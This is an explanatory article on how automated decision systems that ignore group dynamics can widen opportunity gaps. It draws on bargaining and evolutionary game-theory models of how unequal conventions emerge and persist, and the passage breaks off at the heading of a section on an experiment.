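# How automated systems that ignore group dynamics can widen opportunity gaps

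## What opportunity gaps, group conventions and automated decisions are

An opportunity gap is a difference between groups in access to jobs, schooling, fair legal treatment or other chances, among people of similar ability or need. Some gaps come from discriminatory laws or open hostility. Others persist because people have settled into patterns of dealing with one another that give one group less and that no single person can easily break. Employers, schools, police forces and courts now use software to help make decisions about people, and much of that software learns from records of past decisions and their results. If an unequal pattern produced the records, the software can learn that pattern. What then happens to the gap depends partly on group dynamics, meaning how people respond to what others do, both in their own group and in other groups.

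### Opportunity gaps and the groups they run between

The National Academies' *Closing the Opportunity Gap for Young Children* (2023), a US expert committee's report on children up to age eight, defines the opportunity gap as an unequal and inequitable distribution of resources and experiences by race, income, disability, geography and similar factors. The achievement gap is the difference in school results and well-being that follows.

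Most published figures describe results rather than opportunities. *Opportunities and the fairness of economic outcomes*, an OECD paper, reports that across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, one in ten people with low-educated parents goes on to tertiary education, compared with two-thirds of those with highly educated parents. This difference is evidence of an opportunity gap only if researchers compare children of similar ability, or otherwise separate what people chose from what they could not control. The OECD attempts this by estimating how far differences in household income reflect circumstances beyond a person's control, and it treats its estimate as a lower bound.

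Ability is also hard to hold constant, because earlier opportunities shape it. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a firm that predicts job performance from education in a society where richer families get better schooling. Education does predict performance there, so an accurate system will rank richer candidates higher on average. The firm may treat equally skilled applicants alike and still extend a gap that began in school into working life.

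The groups are usually social categories, such as gender, race, age or caste, that people recognise and use when deciding how to treat one another. Groups also differ in composition, which covers how large a group is, what share of it has each trait or skill, and whom its members meet. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) notes that US neighbourhoods are often divided by race but not by gender. A method that suits one category may therefore miss what matters about the other.

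### Conventions

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each person follows because the others do, although another pattern would also have worked. The usual example is which side of the road people drive on. Two oncoming drivers pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, but collide if they choose differently. The choice of side is arbitrary, but once everyone else keeps right, a driver who switches alone only causes a crash. Game theorists, who study how people choose when the result depends on others' choices, call this an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone.

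This account goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In his 1969 analysis, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. People can follow a convention without ever having agreed to it. Some conventions are more stable than others. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note arguing that a person can have conventions with herself, compares these with group conventions. Someone who always feeds her cats at night can switch to mornings tomorrow, but changing a group's convention means changing many people's expectations and behaviour together. Small groups often manage this, but it is very hard for a whole country of drivers.

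Driving on the right treats all drivers alike, but many conventions favor some people over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a dropped phone call. If both people redial, they get busy signals, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. One of them has to call back and pay for the call. In this example, the outcome is worth 2 to the person who waits, 1 to the person who pays, and 0 to both if they fail to reconnect. If a society settles on the rule that the younger person calls back, a younger person would still prefer to wait. But the older person is already waiting, so a younger person who also waits gets 0 instead of 1. The rule is as arbitrary and self-sustaining as driving on the right, but it makes younger people pay for every return call.

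An inequitable convention regularly gives one social category more than another without a difference in contribution. *Inequity and Inequality in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) contrasts this with the norm, common in many societies, that people who contribute equally deserve equal rewards. In *The Origins of Unfairness*, a 2021 interview published by the University of California, Irvine, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor explains that unfair conventions emerge easily in her models of bargaining and divided labour, even when the models contain no gender or racial bias. She adds that such biases do play an important role in real inequity.

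### How an automated decision works

In an automated decision, software applies a rule to a person's record and either makes the decision or produces a score or ranking that guides it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes three ways to create the rule. Programmers may write an existing policy into code, as when an employer's software rejects everyone who lacks a minimum qualification. They may train software to copy human judgements, such as teachers' marks for essays. Or they may use a computer to find patterns in past data that predict some outcome, and base decisions on the predictions.

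A firm that wants to predict which applicants will do well can collect records of past employees. Each record lists some features (education, previous jobs, test results) and an outcome, such as whether the person received a good review after a year. A learning algorithm finds the combinations of features that went with good reviews. The resulting model then gives each new applicant a score, such as 0.7. If the firm has calibrated the scores properly, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 will do well.

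The firm still has to turn the score into a decision. It may set a threshold and interview everyone above it, or a recruiter may work down a ranked list. *Classification*, the textbook's chapter on the statistics, shows that a threshold of one half minimises mistakes if hiring the wrong person is as bad as missing the right one. A firm that thinks bad hires are worse than missed good candidates will set a higher threshold.

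The outcome in the records is a manager's review, so the data reflect how managers judged people as well as how people worked, and the firm has no reviews for applicants it never hired. If developers delete the social category from the records, a model may still be able to infer it from other data. *Classification* mentions that visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue reveals almost nothing, but a model with enough of them can identify gender quite accurately.

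A recruiter who screens with a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read, write and make choices when prompted, doesn't need to assemble records of past employees. The recruiter can give the model a CV and a job description and ask for a score. Past data still affects that score, because the developer trained the model on a huge body of text, most of it unrelated to the firm or the job. The score depends partly on the prompt's wording and partly on learned associations that nobody wrote down. Writing style alone can trigger associations with a social category. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which LLMs made racist associations from African American dialect although the text never mentioned race.

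### Two measures of group fairness

A group fairness measure compares a system's selection or error rates across social categories. An example can illustrate the two most common kinds. Suppose 140 people from two groups apply for a job, half of each group could do it well, and the system selects 70 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 40 |
| Qualified, selected | 40 | 12 |
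| Qualified, rejected | 10 | 8 |
| Unqualified, selected | 10 | 8 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 40 | 12 |
| **Selection rate** | 50/100 = 50% | 20/40 = 50% |
| **False negative rate** (qualified people rejected) | 10/50 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| **False positive rate** (unqualified people selected) | 10/50 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |

Equal selection rates, known in the technical literature as demographic parity or independence, require the system to select the same share of each group. This system meets that requirement because it selects 50% of each group. Equal error rates, also called separation, require the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate in each group. The system fails this requirement because a qualified applicant from group B is twice as likely to be turned away as an equally qualified applicant from group A. This difference is an opportunity gap, and it can't be detected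 from the selection rates.

Some of the harm comes later. Among the people selected, 80% of group A but only 60% of group B are qualified, so group B's recruits will look worse in hindsight. *Classification* describes how a company that chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in another can create a bad track record for the second group in this way. A company can do this without intending to, for example because it has mostly hired from group A and so has better data about that group.

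In this example, the firm could satisfy both measures by bringing both of group B's error rates down to 20%. It would then select 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people, which is again 20 out of 40. But that works only because half of each group is qualified. Suppose instead that only 10 of group B's 40 applicants are qualified. With the same 20% error rates, the system would select 8 of those 10 and 6 of the other 30, or 14 people in all. Group B's selection rate would fall to 35%, compared with 50% for group A. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, a system that does better than chance cannot equalise the selection rate as well as both error rates.

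Which measure should be given up depends a good deal on why the shares differ and whether "qualified" is a fair label. If the label reflects past injustice, equal error rates measured against it don't help much. Some practitioners compare only false negative rates and call the result "equal opportunity", which is a much narrower idea than the absence of an opportunity gap.

### What ignoring group dynamics means

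Both measures come from counts taken at one moment. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people." Part of the problem is that the standard method leaves out group dynamics. Ignoring group dynamics means building or checking a system as if people did not react to its decisions, one person's treatment did not affect another's, decision-makers acted independently, and a group's average described its members.

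Developers may not believe any of this. Much of it is built into the mathematics, which represents a population as a fixed table of people that doesn't change however many times one draws rows from it.

**People do not react.** Each record in such a table already has its outcome, so a prediction cannot change what it predicts. *Classification* notes that reality is often different, since a warning that a student may drop out can prompt help that keeps the student enrolled. Well-known proofs show that when groups have different underlying rates of the outcome, a system generally cannot equalise error rates across them and also make its positive predictions equally reliable for each. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), these proofs also treat the groups' behaviour as fixed. But people who expect rejection may stop applying or training, and later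 records will then seem to justify the rejections. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that a system can change the social world from which its fairness measures come. For example, predictions of crime can bring more patrols and so more arrests.

A thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), lists the neglect of interdependence between individuals, especially in networks and hierarchies, as one of two major limitations of fairness research. Neglecting interdependence means assuming that one person's treatment does not affect another's. In hiring, however, ties between people can have a strong effect. *A broader view of discrimination* cites an observational study in which predominantly White firms were nearly 75% less likely to make a Black hire when they used employee referrals than when they used newspaper advertisements, after controls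 for segregation, city and firm size. A firm that turns one person away may therefore also lose touch with everyone that person would have referred.

**Decision-makers act independently.** The same chapter describes a hypothetical company that hires only people whose names begin with certain letters. The policy is absurd, but rejected applicants can apply elsewhere unless every employer adopts it. Human recruiters disagree with one another a lot, which is inconvenient for employers but gives applicants a second chance. The assumption matters because an error in a model that many employers share can shut someone out of a whole occupation rather than a single job.

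Assuming that a group's average describes all its members can hide harm to some of them. A score of 0.7 describes everyone who gets it, but cannot show which of them will do well. Similarly, a group's error rate cannot show which members the errors affect. In the table, the system rejects 8 of group B's 20 qualified applicants, a false negative rate of 40%. If ten of those 20 are over fifty and all eight rejections fall on them, the rate is 80% for the older applicants and zero for the younger ones. Wang notes that Black women experience racism differently from Black men, and sexism differently from White women, so separate figures for race and gender can miss what happens to them. A system can therefore pass a comparison between two groups while most of the harm falls on people whom nobody counted separately.

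## How groups settle on unequal conventions

The rule that the younger person always calls back disadvantages younger people every time, and none of them can benefit from breaking it alone. Researchers try to explain how a society could arrive at such a rule by using bargaining models in which simulated people learn from experience. The basic model is small enough to work through by hand.

### Bargaining in a single population

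The Nash demand game goes back to the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining in the early 1950s. Two people each demand part of a resource, such as money, free time or credit for joint work. If the demands add up to no more than the resource, both people get what they asked for. If not, bargaining fails and each gets a fallback payoff, called the disagreement point. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) surveys the research on this game and uses a version with a resource of 10, three possible demands and a disagreement point of 0. Each cell in the table below gives the first person's payoff, then the second person's.

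| | Second asks for 3 | Second asks for 5 | Second asks for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First asks for 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | **3, 7** |
| **First asks for 5** | 5, 3 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| **First asks for 7** | **7, 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The bold cells are the equilibria. Someone who asks for 3 while the other person asks for 7 would get nothing by asking for more. The same is true for either person when both ask for 5, though that split is equal. Nothing in the table favors one equilibrium over another.

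The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked in the 1990s which pattern would emerge if many people played the game repeatedly and gradually copied whichever demand earned the most. Suppose a third of the population starts with each demand. Asking for 3 always earns 3. Asking for 5 succeeds with two partners in three and earns 3.33 on average, while asking for 7 succeeds with only one in three and earns 2.33. People therefore stop asking for 7. That makes 5 safer, so more people ask for it, until everyone does.

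A population that starts with very few people asking for 5 can get stuck in what researchers call a fractious state. With these payoffs, about 57% of people ask for 7 and 43% ask for 3. Both demands then earn 3 on average, so nobody has a reason to change, even though many meetings end in failure or leave part of the resource unclaimed. Populations usually settle on equal splitting instead. As a demand spreads in a single population, the people making it meet each other more often, and 5 is the only demand that exactly uses up the resource when both people make it.

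### Adding two tags

Now suppose that half the people have a green tag and half have a yellow one. The tags have nothing to do with ability or need, but people can see them and remember separately how greens and yellows have behaved. Within each group the situation is the same as before, so people will usually learn to split equally. Between the groups, a 7–3 split can now work, because people can use the tags to tell who should ask for 7 and who should ask for 3.

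Let *h* be the share of greens who ask yellows for 7. A yellow who asks for 3 always gets 3. A yellow who asks for 5 gets it unless the partner asks for 7, which gives an average of 5(1 − *h*). When more than 40% of greens ask for 7, this average is below 3, so yellows do better by asking for 3 than by asking for an equal share.

Chance can push a population over that line. Suppose 45% of greens ask yellows for 7, 30% ask for 5 and 25% ask for 3. A yellow averages 2.75 by asking for 5 and 1.75 by asking for 7, so yellows start asking for 3, which they always get. Once 80% of yellows ask for 3 and the rest ask for 5, a green averages 5.6 by asking for 7 but only 5 by asking for 5, so more greens ask for 7. When 90% of greens do, a yellow who asks for 5 averages only 0.5, and the remaining yellows switch to 3. Eventually every green asks for 7 and every yellow asks for 3. With different luck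 at the start, the yellows could have come out ahead, or both groups could have settled on 5.

A yellow who now asks for 5 gets nothing. A green who feels guilty can't do much either. If she asks for 5, her yellow partner still asks for 3 because he expects her to ask for 7, so she loses 2 and nobody receives it. Yellows do better by asking for 5 only if more than 60% of greens stop asking for 7, which requires the kind of joint change that corrections aim for.

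An employer's records from this society would show yellows asking for less pay and getting what they asked for. Software trained on those records to suggest salary offers would suggest lower ones for yellows. No one could tell from the records alone whether yellows care less about money or have learned from experience not to ask for more.

### What the simulations found

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) describes the best-known simulation of this process. Each simulated person, or agent, remembers its most recent opponents' demands. It assumes that the next opponent's demand will be a random draw from that memory and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally it makes a random demand instead.

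An agent that remembers five opponents, three of whom asked for 3, one for 5 and one for 7, will ask for 7 because that has the highest expected payoff. If it asks for 3, it expects to get 3. If it asks for 5, it expects 4, because four of the five remembered demands are compatible with 5. If it asks for 7, it expects 4.2, because three of them are compatible with 7.

Axtell and colleagues gave 50 agents a dark tag and 50 a light one. Each agent remembered its last 20 encounters and chose at random one time in five. They describe four runs from different random starting points. In the first, all the agents came close to splitting equally within 150 rounds. In the second, the two groups split equally with each other, but the light agents did not settle on an equal split among themselves. In the third, after 225 rounds, both groups split equally among themselves, but dark agents took 70% whenever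 they met light ones. In the fourth, the dark agents split equally among themselves and took the larger share from light agents, who did not settle on an equal split among themselves.

These are illustrations, and the paper doesn't give the frequency of each outcome. O'Connor says the model reaches the equal split most often but also consistently reaches the unequal ones. Axtell and colleagues also showed mathematically that equal splitting prevails in the very long run if memories are long, populations are large and random choices are rare, but this can take an extremely long time. Even in a single population of ten agents with a memory of 18, escaping from a fractious state took around a million rounds on average. Escapes from class systems were so rare, even in small populations, that the researchers didn't try to measure them systematically.

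Later work casts doubt on how easily inequity arises. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues, in *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, rebuilt the simulation and checked with Axtell that they were using the same decision rule. Inequitable conventions never appeared with 100 agents and a memory of 20, and appeared only rarely with 20 agents and a memory of five. They became much more common when agents responded only to the most frequent demand in their memory instead of weighing all the demands they remembered. Poza, Santos and colleagues (2011), in *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, placed the agents on a grid and again observed all the lasting patterns of the original model.

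Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, changed how the agents learn. His agents track how much each demand has earned them and gradually forget old results. From unbiased random starts, they never reached a state in which one group always asked for 7 and the other for 3. They reached that state only if one group already leaned towards high demands, and then they stayed in it. Weisbuch concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination but doesn't create it from nothing.

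O'Connor is more confident. In her 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness*, she works through many versions of the model and argues that unfair outcomes are highly likely under many reasonable conditions. Part of the disagreement comes from seemingly technical choices, such as group size, memory length and agents' initial beliefs. In small groups with short memories, a few chance encounters can tip everyone into the same convention. The case that inequitable conventions persist is stronger than the case that they emerge spontaneously, because even in the critical re-analysis they held once they existed.

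### When the two groups need different roles

In the demand game, the groups could have split equally. Some tasks go well only if people do different things, and in those tasks a social category can be useful even to the group that gets the worse role.

Suppose a couple needs one person to earn money and one to run the home. The payoffs are the same as for the dropped phone call: the earner's role is worth 2, the homemaker's role is worth 1, and both people get 0 if they choose the same role. If people had no categories to go by, the population would settle where two-thirds try to be earners. Pairs would then choose the same role more than half the time, and everyone would average 0.67. A rule that men earn and women keep house gives men 2 and women 1. Women do worse than men but better than they would with no rule, which makes the rule harder to change.

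Couples could also take turns, which would be fair. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of O'Connor's book, they often don't because people work better when they specialize and tend to pick up skills by imitating others of their own gender. O'Connor distinguishes tasks that either gender could do equally well, such as weaving or fishing, from tasks that fit typical physical differences, such as hunting large game. Societies are more likely to divide the second kind of task in the same way, but in her models even these tasks could have been assigned to the other gender. In the UCI interview, she says that an early division of labor can benefit everyone to different degrees and still create the conditions for more serious inequality.

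The hawk-dove game is a harsher example. Each person can be aggressive (hawk) or passive (dove), and a hawk does better than a dove only when the opponent is a dove. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested the game with students in eight laboratory sessions, most with 12 participants. Two hawks got 0 each and two doves got 9 each, but when a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 15 and the dove got 3. Participants could switch as often as they liked during two-minute periods. In half of the periods, everyone played against everyone else. In the other half, the researchers split the participants into two groups, and each person played only against members of the other group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the researchers never told participants which one was in force.

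When everyone played everyone, about two-thirds played hawk, as theory predicts, which gives each person about 5. When the groups were separate, play moved clearly towards one group of hawks and one group of doves. If the split becomes complete, the doves earn 3, which is less than the hawks earn and less than they would earn in the undivided population. Learning was enough to produce this split, although the participants had no labels and didn't know when they were playing in separate groups. But it took many rounds. Oprea and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with only 10 to 16 repetitions, two-group play came close to the unequal outcome in just 14% of cases.

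Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, randomly assigned their players visible labels, half red and half blue. When the players played a hawk-dove game, a convention developed that favored one color. Because the labels were random, no earlier difference between reds and blues could have caused the convention.

Neither experiment used the demand game, in which people can ask for half. O'Connor cites several laboratory studies of that game where people almost always asked for half, even when they might have gained by asking for more. People bring ideas of fairness into the laboratory that the simplest simulated agents lack. So the experiments best support the models for situations in which no equal arrangement works smoothly.

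### Unequal power

So far the groups have been identical apart from their tags. Real groups differ in how much they lose if bargaining fails, and the models represent this with different disagreement points. A woman who could earn little on her own after a divorce has a lower disagreement point than her husband when they negotiate over housework.

Nash's solution for two rational bargainers is the split that maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u* is what each person gets and *d* is that person's disagreement point, which is what they get if the two fail to agree. If both disagreement points are 0, a resource of 10 is split equally. If one person has a disagreement point of 4 and the other has 0, the first gets 7 and the second gets 3. The product is then 3 × 3 = 9, whereas an equal split gives 1 × 5 = 5.

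Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, found that power also affects the conventions that whole groups learn. The group with more power becomes more likely to end up with the larger share, even without threatening anyone. Its members have less reason to accept a small share, so they learn to do so more slowly.

Suppose that yellows get *d*, their disagreement point, instead of 0 when bargaining fails. Asking for 3 then gets them more on average than asking for 5 only if the share of greens who ask for 7 exceeds 2/(5 − *d*). This threshold is the 40% line when *d* is 0, and it rises to 50% when *d* is 1 and 67% when *d* is 2. With a better fallback, more greens must ask for 7 before asking for 3 becomes the best choice for yellows.

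Bruner and O'Connor got similar results when they modelled power in other ways. In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, O'Connor gives the example of an established professor working with a graduate student. The professor may have plenty of other projects, so this one matters less, or may be able to publish well alone. Either kind of security makes professors more likely to get the better terms.

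#### When only a few members are powerful

Many women earn as much as their husbands or more and still do more of the housework, which is hard to explain by each couple's own bargaining power. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2021) tested an explanation based on group conventions. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of population size, memory length and demands, and the results they display use demands of 4, 5 and 6. In the simplest version, two groups of five agents bargained, and one member of one group had a higher disagreement point than everyone else.

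As that one agent's disagreement point rose, its whole group became more likely to get the larger share. Agents in the other group learned to make modest demands when they met the powerful agent, and then did the same with everyone who shared its tag. The effect persisted when agents could remember each partner individually, as long as they used their general experience of the group when they met someone new.

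When the researchers paired agents permanently from the start, only the powerful agents gained from their power. When agents first mixed at random for 100 rounds and then formed permanent pairs, ordinary members of the powerful agents' group gained too. With the highest disagreement point tested, 90% of the powerful agents ended up making the high demand, as did 31% of the ordinary members of their group, about twice the share expected if the groups had equal power. In other words, couples bring expectations from everyone they have met before.

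Making a group's powerful members more visible can have the same effect as giving it more of them. LaCroix and O'Connor gave two groups the same number of powerful members but had the second group encounter the first group's powerful members twice as often. The first group gained the advantage. LaCroix and O'Connor compare this with US media that often depict White people as wealthy and Black people as poor.

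#### How an advantage compounds

In these models, a powerful group can still end up with the smaller share because of bad luck early on. This changes if the result of one bargain affects each group's power in the next. A group that regularly gets 7 can save more than a group that gets 3, and those savings raise its disagreement point for the next bargain. When O'Connor built this into a model for her book, one group always gained a lasting advantage, usually the one that had started with more power.

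Such a gap is hard to see in a comparison made at a single point in time. By the time anyone measures it, the richer group has better alternatives, so adjusting for wealth or outside offers removes part of the effect of the earlier convention.

### Why some categories last

An inequitable convention can last only if people can't change their category. A yellow who could become a green would stop asking for 3. In work that O'Connor reviews, Popa and colleagues (2021) let agents change their tags, and inequitable conventions could no longer survive. Members of the losing group switched until the population was effectively a single group again.

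An unequal convention also needs people to read the category correctly. Popa and colleagues found that inequity became less likely as tags became more ambiguous, and the demand game shows why. Suppose that greens and yellows are equally common, mix at random, split equally within their own group, and misread any partner's tag with probability *e*. A green who asks apparent yellows for 7 succeeds only if both people read each other correctly, so the average payoff is 7(1 − *e*)². Asking for 5 gives 5(1 − *e*²). Asking for 7 is therefore better only when people misread fewer than one tag in six. At a 10% error rate it gives 5.67, compared with 4.95 for asking for 5, but at 20% it gives 4.48, compared with 4.80.

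Groups that benefit therefore have reasons to keep categories clear. Bright and colleagues (2022), whose work O'Connor also reviews, found that powerful groups in their models come to rely on markers that are easy to read and hard to change. They think this partly explains why race became a basis of oppression in capitalist societies. Sumptuary laws fit this account. In some places, these rules about dress stopped oppressed racial groups from adopting the clothes of privileged ones.

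Gender may have spread for a different reason. In O'Connor's models, people who use gender to decide who does which task outperform people who don't, because they clash less often. The philosopher Daniel Saunders objected that the models assume people already copy others of their own gender, which would have had little point before there was gendered work to learn. He then built models in which this copying and the division of labor develop together.

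### The objection from history

O'Connor says in the 2025 lecture *Dynamics of Inequity* that inequity in these models requires only that people have social categories, treat others differently according to category, and learn. Nearly every society meets those conditions. But prejudice or conquest could produce the same 7–3 pattern, so the pattern alone can't reveal its cause. LaCroix and O'Connor accept this and describe their results as showing how such conventions could arise. In *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, Nautilus asked O'Connor whether the models play out in the real world, and her answer began with "maybe".

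The philosopher Charles Mills gave a different account of racial hierarchy in *The Racial Contract* (1997). He argued that White people made the contract among themselves, excluded everyone else, and enforced it through colonial rule, slavery and killing. Under such a contract, nobody freely asks for 3, the smaller share in the demand game. One of LaCroix and O'Connor's own examples shows the difficulty. In 1946 Viola Desmond, a prominent member of the Black community in Nova Scotia, sat in the unofficially Whites-only section of a theatre. In the demand game, she would have asked for too much and received nothing, but in fact she was dragged out and convicted of not paying theatre tax.

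O'Connor concedes that the basic models don't capture this kind of oppression, and that even the versions with unequal power leave much of it out. She argues that the basic model is informative because it leaves out force. If identical groups can reach a discriminatory convention from a neutral start, then force isn't necessary to produce one. Adding power makes such a convention more likely. Axtell and colleagues likewise say that class systems can certainly arise through outright coercion.

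That defense depends on the neutral start, from which Weisbuch's agents failed to produce inequity. His results fit Mills's account better, and he points to wars and invasions as causes of long-lasting discrimination. On this reading, force can decide which group asks for 7, and ordinary learning explains why the pattern survives after the force has gone. The two accounts would then explain different things, although in Desmond's case force still helped sustain the pattern.

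A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a moral version of the objection. The reviewer thinks the models "hit the mark" as accounts of how unfairness is likely to arise, but notes that one might call them "bloodless". They seem to relieve oppressors of responsibility, because nobody in them intends the result. The reviewer considers it unfair to hold this against O'Connor, who is clear about the limits of her aims, and leaves historians and social scientists to find where privileged people chose to exploit an unfair convention. In the demand game, a single green who asks for less helps nobody, which suggests that greens who resist a joint change are easier to blame than each green who follows the convention.

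## How the size, makeup and separation of groups affect who loses

The demand game had equal numbers of greens and yellows, so only luck decided which group ended up with more. Most real groups differ in size, and in some models that difference alone makes one group more likely to do better. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) describes a cultural Red King effect, in which a smaller group ends up with less because its members adapt to the larger group faster than the larger group adapts to them.

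The name "Red King" comes from biology. Fast-evolving species often have an advantage over slow ones, which biologists call a Red Queen effect. But when two species depend on each other, the slower one sometimes gets the better terms. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares this to a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer adapt, so the other driver has to.

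### Why a smaller group adapts faster

In an interview with Nautilus, O'Connor gave the example of a business or academic discipline that is 10% women and 90% men. If people meet at random, women meet men in 90% of their encounters, while men meet women in 10% of theirs. Suppose anyone could gain 1 point per encounter with the other gender by changing what they demand. The change would raise a woman's average payoff by 0.9 and a man's by 0.1. In Bruner's model, a demand spreads faster the more its payoff exceeds the average, so women adapt to men about nine times as fast as men adapt to women.

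Whether this hurts the women depends on what people can learn at the start. Suppose people are dividing 10 and a third of each group begins with each demand. The table shows what each demand earns on average against the other group.

| Possible demands | Asking for the low share | Asking for 5 | Asking for the high share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
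| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 1, 5, 9 | 1 | 3.33 | 3 |

When the choices are 4, 5 and 6, asking for 4 is best at first because it always succeeds. Both groups start learning to ask for 4, but the women learn it sooner. Once 80% of women ask men for 4, with 10% asking for 5 and 10% for 6, a man averages 4.8 by asking for 6, 4.5 by asking for 5 and 4 by asking for 4. The men have barely begun to change by then, and they now do best by learning to ask for more.

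In Bruner's simulations of this version of the game, nearly 60% of runs with equal-sized groups ended in an equal split, and each group was equally likely to come out ahead in the rest. When the minority made up 1% of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62% of runs and the larger share in less than 7%. Bruner argues that this mechanism could produce some real minority disadvantage without any prejudice, but doesn't argue that it causes most of it.

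### When being in the minority helps

In the last two rows of the table, the high demand earns more than the low one. Fast learners then give up the low demand first, and the slower group ends up accommodating them. The two demands earn the same when the low one is 2.5, so the advantage should switch from one group to the other near that value.

O'Connor's simulations fit this arithmetic. Her agents, like Axtell and colleagues', remember recent partners and choose the best response. The majority gained when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, and the minority gained when it was 1 or 2. The minority's advantage was weaker, because the groups usually settled on an equal split when the alternative was very unequal. With a low demand of 4.5, the majority was almost certain to get the larger share at some group sizes.

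Bruner found a clearer minority advantage in a different game. Two people want to meet, but one prefers the coffeehouse and the other the teahouse. Both would rather meet at the place they like less than miss each other. When the group that preferred the coffeehouse made up 5% of people, over 64% of simulations ended with the two groups meeting there. This game has no safe low demand, so the quick learners often do best at first by going to the place they prefer.

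The effect also depends on how people learn. It disappeared when Bruner let the same share of each group switch to its best response in every round, because both groups then adapted at the same speed. O'Connor's agents learn only from their own encounters, so minority members build up memories of the majority faster than majority members build up memories of the minority. Two groups that learned from the same published figures would presumably adapt at similar speeds.

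### What tilts the effect against minorities

O'Connor argues that, in practice, minorities are more likely to lose than gain. One reason is risk aversion, which here means that each extra unit matters less than the one before. She values an amount *x* at 3 ln(*x* + 1), so 2 is worth 3.3 and 8 only 6.6. If the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, and all three start out equally common, asking for 2 is worth 3.3 on average and asking for 8 only 2.2. The smaller group then learns to ask for little, which turns its advantage into a disadvantage. O'Connor cites survey research in which people with fewer assets were more risk averse. If that pattern holds, the effect should harm poor minorities more than rich ones.

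Suspicion of strangers can also put a minority at a disadvantage. In another version of the model, agents who had never met the other group sometimes opened with the high demand. With a 90% majority and demands of 3, 5 and 7, making these high openings more common raised the majority's chance of getting the larger share from 20% to about 85%. Minority members met them often and quickly learned to demand less. The same thing happened when agents arrived with a discriminatory habit from elsewhere. O'Connor's example is women entering law, who were a small minority there and had already faced unequal norms outside work.

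Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, studied a harsher situation, the hawk-dove game, with 200 agents. Two doves get 5 each, and a hawk that meets a dove takes all 10. Two hawks fight and get (10 − *C*)/2 each, where *C* is the cost of conflict. Playing hawk is the better choice only if fewer than 10/*C* of the other group are hawks. Everyone's first move is a coin flip, so about half of each group starts as hawks. If *C* is 50, the limit is 20%, so the minority soon meets too many hawks and backs down. If *C* is 12.5, the limit is 80%, so the minority quickly learns to be aggressive instead.

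With these neutral openings, majorities won when the cost of conflict was above 20 and minorities won when it was below. If everyone began as a hawk, the majority won at nearly every cost, and if everyone began as a dove, the minority usually won. Either group did better by starting more aggressively, but if both did so to the same degree, the majority tended to gain more.

Group size has different effects in different models of inequality. In *Can gender inequality be created without inter-group discrimination?*, a simulation of how agents form opinions of one another, the disfavored group was underrepresented at the top whatever its relative size. The economist Martin Kahanec describes a labor market in which minority and majority workers tend to acquire different skills. As the minority grows, its skills become more plentiful and their relative price falls, so its members do worse. In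 Bruner's bargaining model, by contrast, a minority does worse as it shrinks. We couldn't learn much about either mechanism from a correlation between group size and pay in one country without evidence of how people bargain and what skills they have.

### Belonging to two disadvantaged groups

In *The emergence of intersectional disadvantage*, O'Connor, Bright and Bruner (2018) divided a simulated population along two lines, labelled gender and race for illustration. The agents have identical abilities and preferences. Men and White people are the larger groups. If each makes up 90% of the population and the categories are independent, Black women make up 1%. Race matters when agents bargain at work, and gender matters when they bargain in the marketplace. They can ask only for a high share or a low one.

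O'Connor and colleagues first let agents copy anyone who shared the category that mattered in each setting. A Black woman copied all Black people at work and all women in the marketplace. At the most unequal group sizes, White men made the high demand in both settings in 45% of simulations, and Black women did so in 11%. Two independent disadvantages would produce almost exactly these numbers. If the majority wins two-thirds of the time in each setting, White men win in both about 44% of the time and Black women about 11%.

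The figures changed to 76% and 1.5% when agents copied only people who shared both their race and their gender. Black women learned only from one another, as a very small group, and the difference in adaptation speed was much larger.

Unequal power can have a similar result even when groups are the same size. In another version with four equally large groups, White men had a disagreement point of 3 and Black women had 0. When the researchers raised the disagreement point of White women and Black men from 0 to 2.5, those two groups did better, but Black women did worse and eventually made the high demand only about 1% of the time.

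### An experiment with 112 people

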